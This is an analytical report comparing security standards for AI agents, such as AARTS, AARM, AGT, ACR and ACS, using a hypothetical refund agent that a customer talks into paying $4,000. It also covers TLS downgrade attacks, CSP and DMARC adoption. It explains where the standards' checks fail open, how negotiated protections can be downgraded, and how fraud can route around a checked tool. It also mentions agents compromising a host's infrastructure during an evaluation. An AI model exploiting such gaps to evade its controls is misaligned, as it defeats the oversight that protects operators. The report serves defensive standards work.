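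The Basic level of AARTS is much narrower. The draft defines twenty hook points, but a Basic host needs only two of them, at the start of a session and before a tool call. The hook before a tool call must cover only six kinds of tool, which include shell commands, file edits, web requests and MCP calls. A custom refund function written for the shop would fall under "other", which a Basic host may leave out. If the programmer had put the function behind an MCP server instead, the host would have to submit each refund for checking, but the shop would probably never learn which version it had bought.

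Level 1 of the ACR standard requires logs of actions and decisions, identifiers that link related events, records of each agent's identity and purpose, a way to export all this for auditors, and a minimum retention period. Intercepting actions to check them before execution is not required until Level 2. Under the standard's own core principle, however, a system without runtime enforcement "MUST NOT be considered governed". A vendor could therefore truthfully claim Level 1 conformance for a product that the standard classes as ungoverned.

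### When the check itself fails

AGT's Baseline requires any error in evaluating the policy to result in a denial and a log entry. The ACR standard also blocks the action if the control software is unavailable or cannot validate the agent's identity. Tier 1 of APTS requires "Decision Timeout and Default-Safe Behavior".

By contrast, AARTS requires hosts to offer a fail-closed setting, but they "MUST default to fail-open unless explicitly configured otherwise". The draft covers coding assistants and unattended agents, and one of its design goals is that a broken security product should not stop the user's work. As with ACS, that reasoning is weaker for an agent that moves money, and the draft recommends failing closed where the threat is greater.

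A product in its default settings would have trouble meeting both AGT's Baseline and AARTS. When an evaluation fails, AGT requires the product to deny the action, but AARTS lets only a successful evaluation block an action unless someone has chosen to fail closed.

Another AARTS default may matter more. If several programs listen at the same hook, the action goes ahead unless all of them deny it. Suppose the shop's security product denies the $4,000 refund, but an analytics program at the same hook returns "allow" to everything because it only counts events. Read literally, the default lets the refund through. Hosts should allow users to choose a stricter rule, under which a single denial blocks the action, but the shop would have to know about the setting.

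AARM's documents differ on whether enforcement may fail open. Errico's paper lets interception code inside the agent fail open or closed, but recommends failing closed. For hooks that an agent's host company supplies, it requires only an option to fail closed. A later list of checks in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose founder co-chairs the AARM working group, rules out any fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation. A vendor with such a mode could cite the paper in support of it and still not pass the later check.

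The March 2026 *Conformance* document for ACGP, a small protocol, requires hard rules to fail closed. But when the whole checking service is unreachable, the test cases provide for three responses: deny the action, allow it and log it, or reuse an earlier decision. An earlier decision about a $40 refund, for example, would be a poor basis for judging a $4,000 one.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. The shop could ask its payment company for a credential that can refund a card only up to the price of the original order. The $4,000 refund would then fail even if the Guardian had crashed, the host had skipped the hook and the model had treated everything the customer wrote as true.

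Errico argues strongly for least privilege: "Even perfect contextual prevention fails if the agent's execution identity is too powerful". Yet in AARM 1.0 least privilege is requirement R9, a SHOULD that only the Extended level includes. This is hard to reconcile with the standard's threat model, which lists eleven kinds of threat, including credentials with too much access, and requires a conformant implementation to address all of them. A Core product must therefore address over-privileged credentials but doesn't have to meet the one requirement about them. Extended conformance means satisfying all nine requirements, but under Bradner's definition an implementer can satisfy a SHOULD by having a good reason to ignore it. Errico probably means that Extended products must limit their credentials, and MUST would be the better word for that level.

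Other standards include parts of the idea. AGT's Advanced level runs code in four rings with different privileges, much as an operating system separates itself from ordinary programs. At its Comprehensive level, AARTS lets a security product limit which tools a subagent may use. APTS comes closest to a minimum requirement, since Tier 1 includes a list of permitted actions that something outside the model has to enforce, although managing the agent's credentials isn't included until Tier 2. That list only partly helps the shop, because "issue refund" has to be on it and the problem is the amount refunded.

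This gap is probably commercial rather than technical. The payment company issues the credential and the shop configures it, so a vendor of checking software cannot promise that either has done its part well. A standard can still require the software to refuse to start with an unlimited credential, or at least to warn about it.

### Identity and logs

A cryptographic identity lets others confirm which agent took an action. AARM requires one at Core, where each action record must be verifiably bound to an agent's identity. Resilient Cyber's list adds the human the agent acts for, the service account, the session and the permissions in force at the time. AGT doesn't require one until Standard, where each agent receives a signing key that never leaves the agent's process. That stops another agent from impersonating it, but an attacker who takes over the process can sign anything.

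In the ACR standard, Level 1 records the agent's identity, which may be no more than a name in a log, and Level 2 binds that identity to the action. AARTS identifies the host by a name that the host picks for itself. The AARTS draft does require, as a MUST, a secure channel between a host and a remote security product. It twice refers to section 10.1 for the details, but that section is about whether to trust configuration files, so the requirement is left unexplained.

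Standards that agree on "tamper-evident" logs can still require different records. AGT's Baseline chains its entries by hash, as ACS does, and anyone with a copy can check the chain offline. But Baseline does not require signatures, and its chain has the same weakness as the ACS one against a vendor who controls the whole log. The stricter AARM Core requires each record to contain the original action, the decision, the time and the policy context, and Resilient Cyber's version includes the parameters and a signature that anyone can check offline. An auditor of the refund agent could therefore confirm that the Guardian allowed $4,000, which a record under the ACS core may not show.

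The ACR standard requires protected storage only for high-risk events, and an append-only log is enough. The refund is guaranteed to appear there only if someone classed refunds as high-risk. In AARTS, keeping an audit log is a SHOULD. Implementations that keep one must record denials and questions to the user, but they may record only a sample of the actions they allow. That suits a security team hunting for attacks, which show up as denials. But a shop that has lost money wants to investigate a refund that the checker allowed, and the log may omit it.

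APTS has the most demanding minimum requirements for logs. Tier 1 requires hash chains, hashes of all evidence, and logs of the agent's reasoning and the alternatives it considered. This may be because penetration testers already have to prove to clients what they touched and what they left alone. The requirement to separate the log from the agent's runtime, so that a compromised agent cannot reach it, starts at Tier 2.

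### Memory and subagents

AARTS has the most detailed protection against planted memories, such as the refund agent's note about always paying one customer in full. All of this protection is at the Comprehensive level. The host reports each write to memory, with its content, and must wait for a verdict. It also reports what the agent is about to read back from memory.

The Comprehensive level also covers a less obvious form of memory, the summary a host makes when it condenses a long conversation. The summary may leave out details that matter for security. The refund agent's summary, for example, might keep the customer's claim that a manager approved $4,000 but omit that the Guardian has already refused it. A security product at this level can compare the versions before and after condensing, reject the summary, or restore the missing warning.

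AARM lists memory poisoning and the spread of malicious instructions between agents among its eleven threats, but has no separate requirement for either. Its Core requirement to keep a record of the session helps within a single conversation, but helps less with a note the agent saved last week. Errico defers rules for coordinating several agents until version 2.0. APTS makes control over persistent memory a SHOULD at Tier 2.

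At AGT's Standard level, no agent can pass on more trust to a subagent than it has itself. If the refund agent may approve up to $100, a subagent it creates cannot approve $200. AARTS has a similar limit at its Comprehensive level. Below those levels, a vendor could carefully restrict the main agent and then let it hand the job to an unrestricted one.

### Evidence from hardware

Even with signatures and hash chains, the shop must still trust whoever holds the keys and runs the software. Hardware can reduce the need for that trust. Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory stays encrypted even to the machine's owner. The processor can also produce a signed measurement, which is a hash of the software it loaded. A shop that knows the correct hash for the Guardian can check that the vendor ran an unaltered copy.

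AGT requires this kind of protection only at its Advanced level, where the agent's signing key must be in secure hardware. Microsoft intends this level for cases where a regulator or business partner cannot trust the operator. TRACE is more specific about the resulting evidence. Poireault describes a single verifiable record that links the environment, the software, the policies, the classes of data and the tools that the agent used. Microsoft's toolkit can produce such records, and a public append-only log can store them.

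OPAQUE argued for TRACE by citing an incident in which OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. It correctly argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. Hardware evidence does prove this, but not whether the controls were any good. If the Guardian's rule accepts any refund with "yes" in the approval field, a TRACE record will provide strong evidence that the correct software applied the approved rule, even if it wrongly paid out $4,000. The measurement also covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the agent can issue store credit through a tool outside that area, the record need not include it.

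### The refund agent at the lowest level

Suppose four vendors each sell the shop a refund agent, and each claims to meet only the lowest level of a different standard. If an agent has a checker, it denies refunds above the order total. A customer who bought a $40 kettle asks for a $4,000 refund, and the model agrees.

The AGT Baseline and AARM Core products both block the payment, and both should still block it if the checker breaks down. The AARM product must then produce a record bound to the agent's identity, while the AGT product needs only an unsigned chain. The AARTS Basic product blocks the payment only if the refund tool is one of the six kinds it must cover and the checker hasn't crashed. Otherwise, it pays. The ACR Level 1 product pays the $4,000 and logs it correctly.

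Unlike the other three minimums, AARM Core also requires its checker to test whether an action fits the agent's stated intent, as well as whether a rule permits it. Errico's standard example is an assistant that reads customer data and then emails an outsider, although its user asked for neither. The refund agent is a harder case because the customer talking to it is trying to cheat it. The customer asked for $4,000 and the agent is about to send it, so the payment matches the customer's request. The check helps only if the intent comes from the shop, for example "refund faulty goods up to the order total". AARM defines intent as the task assigned to the agent at the start, which allows that reading, but if a product took intent from the user's first message, its check would miss the fraud.

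APTS was written for a different kind of agent, but its Tier 1 includes a requirement called "Authority Claim Detection & Rejection" that fits this fraud almost exactly. None of the four standards for general agents lists such a check at its lowest level.

TRACE's hardware records aside, none of the lowest levels also requires limits on the credentials an agent holds, checks on what it saves to memory, limits on what it passes to subagents, or labels showing where data came from. Only APTS requires a component inventory at this level, with Tier 1 calling for a list of dependencies and disclosure of the underlying model.

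Some of these omissions are easy to defend. Hardware evidence costs money, and a company that runs its own agent doesn't need to prove anything to itself. Requiring memory checks of every product would also be pointless, since many agents have no lasting memory. But a standard could require the checks only for agents with lasting memory, and set subagent requirements only for agents that have subagents, without adding work for simpler products. Leaving out credential limits is harder to excuse, because every agent that can do harm holds a credential of some kind.

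### Requirements that rise with autonomy

ADL requires a file that describes an agent to contain five things: the ADL version, the agent's name, a description, the agent's own version, and a classification of the data it handles. The agent's tools, permissions, security settings and cryptographic identity are all optional. ADL's governance profile sorts agents into tiers by how much autonomy they have, and the higher tiers require fields that are optional in the core.

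Under AGT or AARM, by contrast, the vendor chooses a level, and the choice need not depend on what the agent does. An agent that drafts refunds for an employee to approve and an agent that issues them unsupervised can both claim Baseline. If requirements follow autonomy, the vendor of the unsupervised agent must meet stricter requirements than the vendor of the drafting agent, and cannot avoid them by claiming a lower level.

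Nederveld's core specification makes profiles an optional part of the file, so a vendor who never declares the governance profile is not bound by its rules. A vendor who does declare it still has to describe the agent's autonomy honestly. The core also requires each file to contain enough information for someone else to decide whether to deal with the agent. A refund agent whose file omits its payment tool and permissions clearly fails that test, but software that checks the format could not detect the failure because all five mandatory fields are present. Even a complete file only declares limits, and another component has to enforce them.

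APTS also ties its requirements to autonomy, partly by restricting the agent. Judging by the titles of its Tier 1 requirements, at the lowest grade of autonomy a person picks the target and the technique, and the tool carries out a single technique without chaining steps by itself. Requirements for tools that run a complete attack begin at Tier 2, and verified containment for the most autonomous tools is a MUST at Tier 3. In the shop example, the same design would mean that a vendor with few protections could sell an agent that prepares refunds for an employee to send, but would have to add the protections before selling one that sends refunds itself.

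## How two systems agree on protections when they connect

Two products can both support a strong protection and still run without it, because many systems choose their protections each time they connect, in a step called negotiation. One side lists what it supports, the other picks from the list, and the result can be weaker than either side's best. If a host can write signatures and provenance labels, and a Guardian can check signatures and inventories, they have only signatures in common. They can't use labels or inventories until the product that lacks support adds it. A downgrade is avoidable, because both sides support stronger protection than the connection uses. An attacker or a configuration mistake can cause one.

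Protocols usually end a connection over some differences and tolerate others. In the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents, the client opens with the latest version it supports, and an agent that lacks that version answers with the latest one it has. If the client can't use that version either, it SHOULD close the connection and inform the user. But every capability in the opening request is optional, so if one is missing, the session continues with fewer features. ACS treats its profiles much as the Agent Client Protocol treats capabilities.

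### The ACS handshake

Call the list of profiles that the host sends in the ACS handshake H, the profiles that the Guardian supports G, and the profiles that the Guardian's policy needs R. The set A that the Guardian accepts can contain at most the overlap:

A ⊆ H ∩ G

A strict Guardian starts the session only if R ⊆ A, meaning that everything its policy needs is in the accepted set.

Suppose the refund agent's host supports Trace, Provenance, Crypto and Audit on top of the core, and the shop's Guardian supports Trace, Crypto and Audit. Normally the session uses the three they share. Then the vendor ships an update with a configuration file that lists only the core. If R contains nothing beyond the core, the Guardian accepts the session. Both products still support Crypto and Audit, and both still conform, but the record of the next $4,000 refund may not include the amount.

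If the shop has put Crypto and Audit in R, the Guardian can refuse to connect to a host that doesn't support both. The May 2026 draft of the Agent Control Standard makes refusal a MAY, so a Guardian that detects the gap and continues also conforms. The outcome then depends on how the programmer wrote the Guardian's rules. For example, the shop may want only the order system to approve large refunds. If the host sends no provenance labels, a refund request passes under the rule "deny when the label points to a customer's message" but fails under "allow only when the label points to the order system".

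Refusing the session protects the shop only if the host then stops work. If the host treats a refused session like an unreachable Guardian, the fail-open default could let it keep paying refunds without any checks.

Conformance guarantees only the core protections, and anything above the core depends on R, which is a local setting. Two organizations could buy the same agent and Guardian and end up with different protection if they set R differently. A buyer would learn more from the Guardian's policy file than from either product's list of profiles.

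### Export-grade ciphers

Browsers and websites have long used this kind of arrangement through Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects the connections between them. US export rules of the 1990s restricted strong cryptography, so TLS 1.0 and its predecessor SSL 3.0 included deliberately weakened options, known as export-grade ciphers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) is a condensed version, for a wider audience, of a paper first presented in 2015 about one of these options, DHE_EXPORT.

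DHE_EXPORT weakened Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two systems create a shared key over a public connection. The browser and server use the same large prime p and number g. The server picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p, the remainder when gᵇ is divided by p. The browser does the same with its own secret a. Each side then computes gᵃᵇ mod p, which serves as the key. An eavesdropper has to recover a or b, which is impractical when p is long enough, but DHE_EXPORT limited p to 512 bits.

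After the export rules lapsed, many servers kept the weak options to support old clients. This was unsafe even though modern browsers never asked for those options. Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016) explain why with a small example in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*. A sends B the list "strong, weak". An attacker on the network deletes "strong". B picks "weak" and signs its choice. Because B's signature covers the choice but not the list, A receives a genuine signature on an option it did offer, and neither notices the deletion.

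In the talk *No more downgrades*, Bhargavan listed five downgrades of TLS between December 2014 and January 2016. FREAK, from March 2015, reduced a 2,048-bit key for RSA (another public-key method) to 512 bits. It relied on a bug that let some browsers accept an export-grade key they had not requested. Logjam followed in May and needed no such bug, because the flaw was in the protocol.

In Logjam, the browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman and the attacker changes the offer to DHE_EXPORT. The server replies with a signed 512-bit prime. The signature doesn't cover the name of the chosen option, so the attacker can relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the browser accepts the short prime. To detect tampering, TLS has each side end the handshake by sending a code computed over all the messages it has seen, and the codes won't match if anyone has altered a message. But the key for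 the codes comes from the exchange that the attacker has weakened, so an attacker who can break that exchange quickly enough can forge the codes.

Adrian and colleagues showed that this was practical. After a week of computing on each of the two most common 512-bit primes, they could break an individual exchange in about 70 seconds. Of the leading sites that accepted DHE_EXPORT, 92% used one of those two primes. In March 2015 the team scanned the million most popular domains and found that 8.4% of the 539,000 offering encrypted connections were vulnerable, or about 45,000 sites. Bhargavan and colleagues reported that about 25% of web servers still supported export-grade ciphers of some kind, some fifteen years after their deprecation.

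The browsers in these attacks had already removed the weak option from their own lists. Bhargavan and colleagues judge a protocol by whether switching off the settings that lead to a weak mode is enough to stop attacks on it. TLS up to version 1.2 failed this test, because a browser that had dropped export-grade ciphers was still at risk if the server accepted those ciphers.

### What TLS 1.3 changed

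Bhargavan and colleagues formalized the test as a definition. A function takes the two sides' configurations and returns the mode they would choose if nobody interfered. A protocol is downgrade secure if the two sides can never complete a connection in any other mode, even under attack. SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, meets the definition when both sides authenticate with public keys, because each signs all the messages that determine the outcome. The key-exchange protocols of IPsec, a widely used standard for virtual private networks, do not meet it.

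An early draft of TLS 1.3 failed too. The server signed the whole exchange, but an attacker could still force the connection back to TLS 1.2 and use the old attacks there. The researchers and the TLS working group fixed this by having the server put the highest version it supports inside a random value that it already sends and signs. An updated browser can then detect that someone has forced an older version, while software without the update ignores this information and keeps working.

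The current text of the standard is Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, from July 2026. TLS 1.3 removed every encryption algorithm its designers considered legacy, along with the older RSA key exchange and custom Diffie-Hellman groups. When a server authenticates with a certificate, its signature now covers the entire handshake. The 2026 revision also forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 or 1.1. If the two sides share no acceptable parameters, the server MUST abort the handshake.

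TLS 1.3 still has options. For example, a site can choose whether to ask visitors for certificates, and a connection can start faster by giving up some security properties. Removing all choice would have caused other problems. As Bhargavan and colleagues point out, operators responded to attacks on TLS by switching off weak algorithms, which they could do only because the protocol had others. Where a protocol lacks that flexibility, developers improvise, for instance by retrying a failed connection with an older version. So it is sensible for the ACS-Crypto profile to allow several algorithms, including hybrids that pair a new signature with an older one during a transition, but the old algorithms become a danger if nobody removes them later.

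ACS can use part of the TLS solution. Since June the core has required a signature based on a shared secret that exists before the session begins. If the signature covers the handshake, an attacker on the network can't shorten the host's list unnoticed, and the circular weakness that Logjam exploited does not arise.

However, a signature does not protect against a host that leaves some of its capabilities off its list. TLS assumes two honest parties with an attacker between them. In the shop's case, the vendor who configures the host may benefit most from a vague record, and the vendor's signature on a short list is genuine. A Guardian could address this by storing the host's list and raising an alarm if Audit later disappeared from it. Browsers do something similar under HTTP Strict Transport Security, a 2012 standard. After a site sends a browser this policy, the browser refuses unencrypted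 connections to the site for a set period. The Guardian could also write both sides' lists into the session record as the first entry, so that an auditor could later see what each had offered. The draft requires the record to include changes to an agent's inventory under Inspect-Dynamic, but its conformance rules do not mention the handshake lists.

### Mandatory to implement, mandatory to use

The IETF faced the question of export-grade security before TLS 1.0 existed. At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, its members came down overwhelmingly in favour of the best security available, whatever national policies required. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, known as RFC 3365, turned that consensus into a formal rule that IETF standards MUST make use of appropriate strong security mechanisms. (TLS 1.0 had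 included the export options anyway, in 1999.)

A protection is mandatory to implement if every product must contain it, and mandatory to use if every connection must have it switched on. RFC 3365 requires developers to implement protections so that users can turn them on when needed, but it doesn't require the people who run the software to use them. The requirement covers even products meant only for closed networks, because such products tend to end up on the open internet. Similarly, a shop could easily build an agent to help its own staff with refunds and later connect it to customers.

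If every ACS product had to ship Crypto and Audit, but operators could leave them off, the number of possible declarations would fall from 48 to 12, because only Trace, Provenance and the three states of Inspect would still vary between products. More usefully, an operator could require Crypto and Audit in its Guardian's policy without worrying that many products would be unable to connect. Operators who may now have to change vendors to meet a strict policy would only have to change a setting.

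There would still be 48 ways to run a product, though. An operator who never changed the setting would get the vendor's default, and "ACS-conformant" would describe the software but not how it was set up in the session that paid out $4,000. Similarly, nearly every server vulnerable to Logjam also supported stronger cryptography, but that support alone didn't protect anyone.

Agents raise a further difficulty because RFC 3365 relies on the user being able to turn the protections on. If the vendor hosts both the refund agent and its Guardian, the vendor is the operator, and only it can turn them on, even though the log is supposed to record the vendor's own conduct. Mandatory implementation then does little for the shop unless the standard also lets the shop turn the protections on, or at least find out whether they are on.

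Public-key signatures also require someone to issue keys, store them and replace them after a leak, and a small coding tool may gain little from that work. The request hash in Audit needs no keys, so the standard could reasonably require its use everywhere. It could also require every system to implement Crypto, but require its use only for agents that move money or do something comparably hard to reverse.

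### Complexity against partial protection

Even well-chosen options add complexity. That was the main complaint in Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier's classic critique, *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* (1999). They blamed the complexity on a committee process that added options to satisfy every faction. Two machines that only needed to authenticate their packets could do it in four ways, because IPsec had two protocols for the job, each with two modes. They argued that nobody can properly review or test a system like that, and that users will pick bad combinations. They recommended deleting one of the protocols and one of the modes, and making authentication compulsory in what remained.

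One of their worries was that IPsec allowed encryption without authentication, which hides a message but doesn't stop someone from tampering with it. In 2006, Kenneth Paterson and Arnold Yau demonstrated practical attacks on Linux's implementation of this encryption-only mode.

Most ACS profiles do different jobs. Tracing can't replace signing, for example, so offering both isn't the duplication that Ferguson and Schneier objected to. Their argument applies more strongly within individual profiles. Inspect and Trace each accept any one of several formats, so a company whose monitoring software reads only OCSF could buy a product that truthfully claims Trace but provides traces only in OpenTelemetry.

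Despite their criticism of IPsec, Ferguson and Schneier recommended it to anyone whose alternative was an unprotected network. Viktor Dukhovni turned a similar idea into a general design principle in RFC 7435, *Opportunistic Security: Some Protection Most of the Time* (2014). For years, protocols had tended to offer either full protection or none, and full protection took so much work that most traffic was sent unencrypted. Dukhovni proposed that systems start from no protection and use the strongest protection the other side supports. Encryption without authentication doesn't stop an active attacker, but it does stop passive eavesdropping, which is easy to do on a large scale.

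Mail servers can fall back to an unencrypted connection when they share no cipher. In the Logjam scans, 14.8% of mail servers that offered encryption were vulnerable, a much higher share than among leading websites. Many operators may have kept a weak cipher partly because removing it risked leaving old senders with no encryption at all.

The argument for partial protection is weaker for the refund agent, because its attackers do more than passively listen to the network. If refunds go through the Guardian and store credit doesn't, a customer who wants $4,000 will ask for store credit. Partial protection still helps against the agent's own mistakes, which aren't aimed at the unprotected actions, and an ordinary log is much better than no log when the shop wants to find out what went wrong.

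RFC 7435 sets two conditions on opportunistic security. It must not override an explicit policy that demands stronger protection, and systems must not present unauthenticated encryption to users, or in logs, as equivalent to authenticated encryption. ACS could meet the first condition by changing one word, so that a Guardian MUST refuse a host that lacks a profile its policy needs. The bare claim "ACS-conformant" does not meet the second condition, but a claim that named the profiles in use would.

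### A profile that removes options

Profiles can also remove choices. OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. It gives the app an access token, so the app can act for you without learning your password. The specification, RFC 6749 (Hardt, 2012), leaves so much open that it warns that on its own it is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations".

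Banks needed stricter protections than plain OAuth requires, so the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, wrote a profile of OAuth called FAPI, initially for financial services. Regulators in several countries have since taken it up. FAPI 2.0 permits far fewer ways to obtain a token than plain OAuth does. It bans the flow in which an app collects the user's password and the one that delivers a token through the browser's address bar. The app must first send the details of its request directly to the bank's server, so nobody can alter them in the user's browser. Anyone who steals a plain OAuth token can usually use it, but FAPI ties each token to a private key that the app holds, so a thief needs the key as well.

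This is close to the W3C's meaning of "profile", a subset tailored to one community. An ACS profile adds something to a core that is complete without it, whereas FAPI makes optional parts of OAuth and its extensions compulsory and forbids others. A bank that claims to comply with FAPI 2.0 therefore may not accept weaker requests. FAPI still allows some choice, including two ways to tie a token to a key. It puts signed messages for later disputes in a separate profile, so evidence for auditors was evidently considered too much to require of everyone here too.

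The OpenID Foundation maintains an open-source test suite for FAPI. Some tests send a request without a required protection, such as proof of the token's key, and the server passes only if it refuses the request. Ordinary tests of whether a feature works would miss a server that fails this check, because a server can handle protected requests correctly and still accept unprotected ones, as the servers vulnerable to Logjam did.

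A comparable ACS profile for agents that move money could require Provenance, Crypto and Audit, specify one trace format, and forbid failing open on payment tools. To test a deployment, a tester could connect a host that lists only the core and attempt a refund. The deployment would pass if the Guardian refused the session and no money left the account.

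## Whether a low minimum leads adopters to stronger protection

A strict profile protects only the customers of vendors who adopt it. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) expects vendors to start with its small core and add stronger profiles later, and most other agent standards with levels depend on a similar expectation. All of these standards are too new to show whether vendors will do so. Web security has a much longer record with optional protections, and the results vary widely. Almost every popular website now encrypts its connections, which was optional and fairly unusual in 2015. But about half of the domains that publish a policy against forged email have left it on a setting that blocks nothing.

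### The bet behind a small core

The best argument for a low minimum is arithmetic. Suppose a demanding agent standard would attract 100 vendors, who would all implement signatures, provenance labels and complete logs. An easier standard attracts 1,000 vendors, and 150 of them later add those protections. The easier standard ends up with 150 strongly protected products rather than 100, plus 850 that at least have a Guardian. If H vendors would adopt the demanding standard and L would adopt the easier one, the easier one produces more strong products whenever s, the share of its adopters who move up, is large enough:

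s > H / L

Here the threshold is only 10%, so most adopters can stay at the bottom forever without refuting the case for a low minimum.

Because all 1,000 vendors share a message format, the 850 without signatures can still add them later, and anyone who writes a Guardian can sell it for use with a thousand products. Vendors of lower-risk agents can also spend less, since a coding tool that edits files on its owner's laptop doesn't need the same evidence as an agent that sends refunds.

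OWASP acted on this reasoning when it revised its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for web applications with three levels. According to SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0*, Level 1 of version 4 had 131 controls because OWASP had included whatever a tester could check from outside the application. Many teams avoided the standard, or implemented parts of it without reaching Level 1. OWASP's *Roadmap to version 5.0* proposed moving items from Level 1 to Level 2 to make the standard easier to adopt, and basing the levels on risk rather than ease of testing. Version 5.0, released in 2025, has a smaller Level 1. Level 3, which had added only about 20 requirements to Level 2, now adds around 90. In a conference talk on the new version, Yardeni (2026) explained that the levels no longer stand for "minimum", "standard" and "advanced".

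The opposing argument is that adopters stop once they meet the minimum for claiming conformance. Customers ask whether a product conforms, and once the vendor can say yes, adding another protection costs money without changing the answer. That would make s small. An easy standard might also attract some vendors who would otherwise have done the full work, because they could make the same claim for less money.

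OWASP evidently saw this danger too. Its roadmap called for making clear that Level 1 "does not prove compliance", and that only Levels 2 and 3 do. Under that plan, a team could start at Level 1 but would have to reach Level 2 before claiming compliance, whereas under ACS implementing the core is enough.

### Content Security Policy: many policies, few strict ones

A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules about what a page may load and run. Its main purpose is to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into someone else's page, for example by hiding it in a product review on a shop's website. If an employee of the shop opened that page while logged in, the script could issue refunds in the employee's name. Under a strict policy, the browser runs only scripts the shop has approved.

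A policy can also contain the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which allows any script written directly into the page. Injected scripts usually arrive that way, so a site that uses the keyword still has a CSP but loses most of the protection against them.

In 2016, Lukas Weichselbaum and three colleagues at Google measured the problem in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, using a search engine's index of about 100 billion pages. They found 26,011 distinct policies, and 94.68% of those that tried to limit scripts were ineffective. Besides `unsafe-inline`, a common mistake was to approve every script from a popular host, since 14 of the 15 hosts that sites approved most often had something an attacker could misuse. The team recommended using a nonce instead, a one-time code that the server puts in the policy and on each of its own scripts so that the browser can tell those scripts from injected ones.

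Many more sites have adopted CSP since then. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* draws on a daily crawl of the million most popular sites. On 13 June 2026, 819,002 of them answered and 170,057 had a CSP, up from about 1,400 in 2016. But 46.8% of the policies contained `unsafe-inline`. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, put the figure at 92%.

The two percentages differ mainly because Report URI counts all policies, while HTTP Archive counts only those with a rule about scripts. In HTTP Archive's data, five of the most common policies without such a rule together account for about 54% of policies on mobile pages. They protect the page only by keeping its content on encrypted connections or by stopping other sites from displaying it inside their own, so they don't stop an injected script.

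HTTP Archive also points out that browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some policies, such as those that combine a nonce with the `strict-dynamic` keyword. About 20% of policies with script rules had a nonce. Even if browsers ignored `unsafe-inline` in all of those, roughly 72% of policies with script rules would still let inline scripts run. The share of sites with a CSP rose from 18.5% to 21.9% in a year, while use of these keywords barely changed.

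Report URI, which sells CSP monitoring, has a convincing explanation. To remove `unsafe-inline` safely, the owner has to know every inline script on every page, including those added by other departments, such as marketing. A mistake breaks the page, which might be the checkout page. The owner can first run the policy in report-only mode, in which browsers block nothing but report what they would have blocked. Somebody still has to read the reports and fix the pages.

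Companies that move to stronger protection seem to benefit. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* links Google's move to enforced policies with a fall in cross-site scripting's share of the company's payouts for reported vulnerabilities, from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. That share would also fall if Google paid more for other kinds of bug, and Google probably made other improvements in those years.

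Most CSP adopters have weak policies, which supports the view that adopters stop early. However, 41,936 policies contained a nonce in June 2026, about thirty times the number of sites that had any policy in 2016. A nonce alone doesn't make a policy strict, and nobody knows how many sites would have adopted a CSP that never allowed `unsafe-inline`. Still, the low minimum may well have passed the H / L test despite the high share of weak policies.

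### DMARC and the mailbox providers

Anyone can put a shop's address in the "From" line of an email. A fraudster might do this to tell customers that their refund is ready and ask for their card numbers. DMARC lets a domain's owner publish a record of how they want mail providers to handle messages that fail a check on the sender. The owner can request that providers reject these messages or quarantine them, which usually means sending them to the spam folder. The owner can also choose `p=none`, which requests no action.

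A shop that sends invoices through one company and newsletters through another may lose some of its own mail if it starts with `reject`. If it starts with `p=none` and a reporting address in its DMARC record, it receives reports of who is sending in its name. It can then correct the setup of the legitimate senders and turn on enforcement. DMARC is therefore designed for adopters to start with a low setting and move up, which is also the hope behind the agent standards.

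In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record, and Microsoft followed in 2025. A record with `p=none` was enough. According to EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains had a valid record in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Berezin (2026) used daily snapshots of the top million domains' public records in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* and found a visible step up in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived.

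Enforcement has lagged behind adoption. In August, Chenard (2026) looked up the records of the top 100,000 domains, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers about 5.5 million domains. The table compares both surveys with the others.

| Survey | Sample | Have a DMARC record | Of those, enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard, August 2026 | Top 100,000 domains | 58.1% | 64.0% |
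| Report URI, June 2026 | 819,002 of the top million sites | 48.7% | 48.6% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million domains | About 46% | 46.9% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | Top 1.8 million domains | 52.1% | About 44% |
| DMARCguard, 2026 | 5.5 million domains | 30.4% | 42.0% |

The surveys define enforcement slightly differently. Berezin, for instance, counts a domain as enforcing only if its policy applies to all of its mail. Most of the surveys come from companies that sell help with DMARC and so have a reason to emphasize the gap. But anyone can look up the records, and the surveys agree fairly well. The most popular domains enforce more often, and Chenard found that enforcement also declines with popularity within the top 100,000.

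The share of adopters that enforce can be low even when some adopters move to stronger protection. Suppose 30 of 100 domains have a record and 15 enforce it. A new rule then brings in 20 more domains at `p=none`, while five of the original 30 turn on enforcement. The number that enforce rises from 15 to 20, but their share of domains with a record falls from 50% to 40%. Berezin found that the share fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days, and newcomers could have caused that drop in the same way. Finding out would require following individual domains from their first record onwards.

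The wording of the records is better evidence. The most common record in Berezin's data contains only the DMARC version and `p=none`, and 58,064 domains publish it. Another 32,682 publish the same text without the final semicolon. Neither version has a reporting address, so the owners receive none of the reports that would help them move to a stronger policy. Together they make up a fifth of all records and more than a third of those that don't enforce. Berezin concludes that people copied them to satisfy a checklist and never returned to them. Valimail (2026) also thinks many companies chose `p=none` to satisfy the mailbox providers, without realizing that it doesn't protect their domains.

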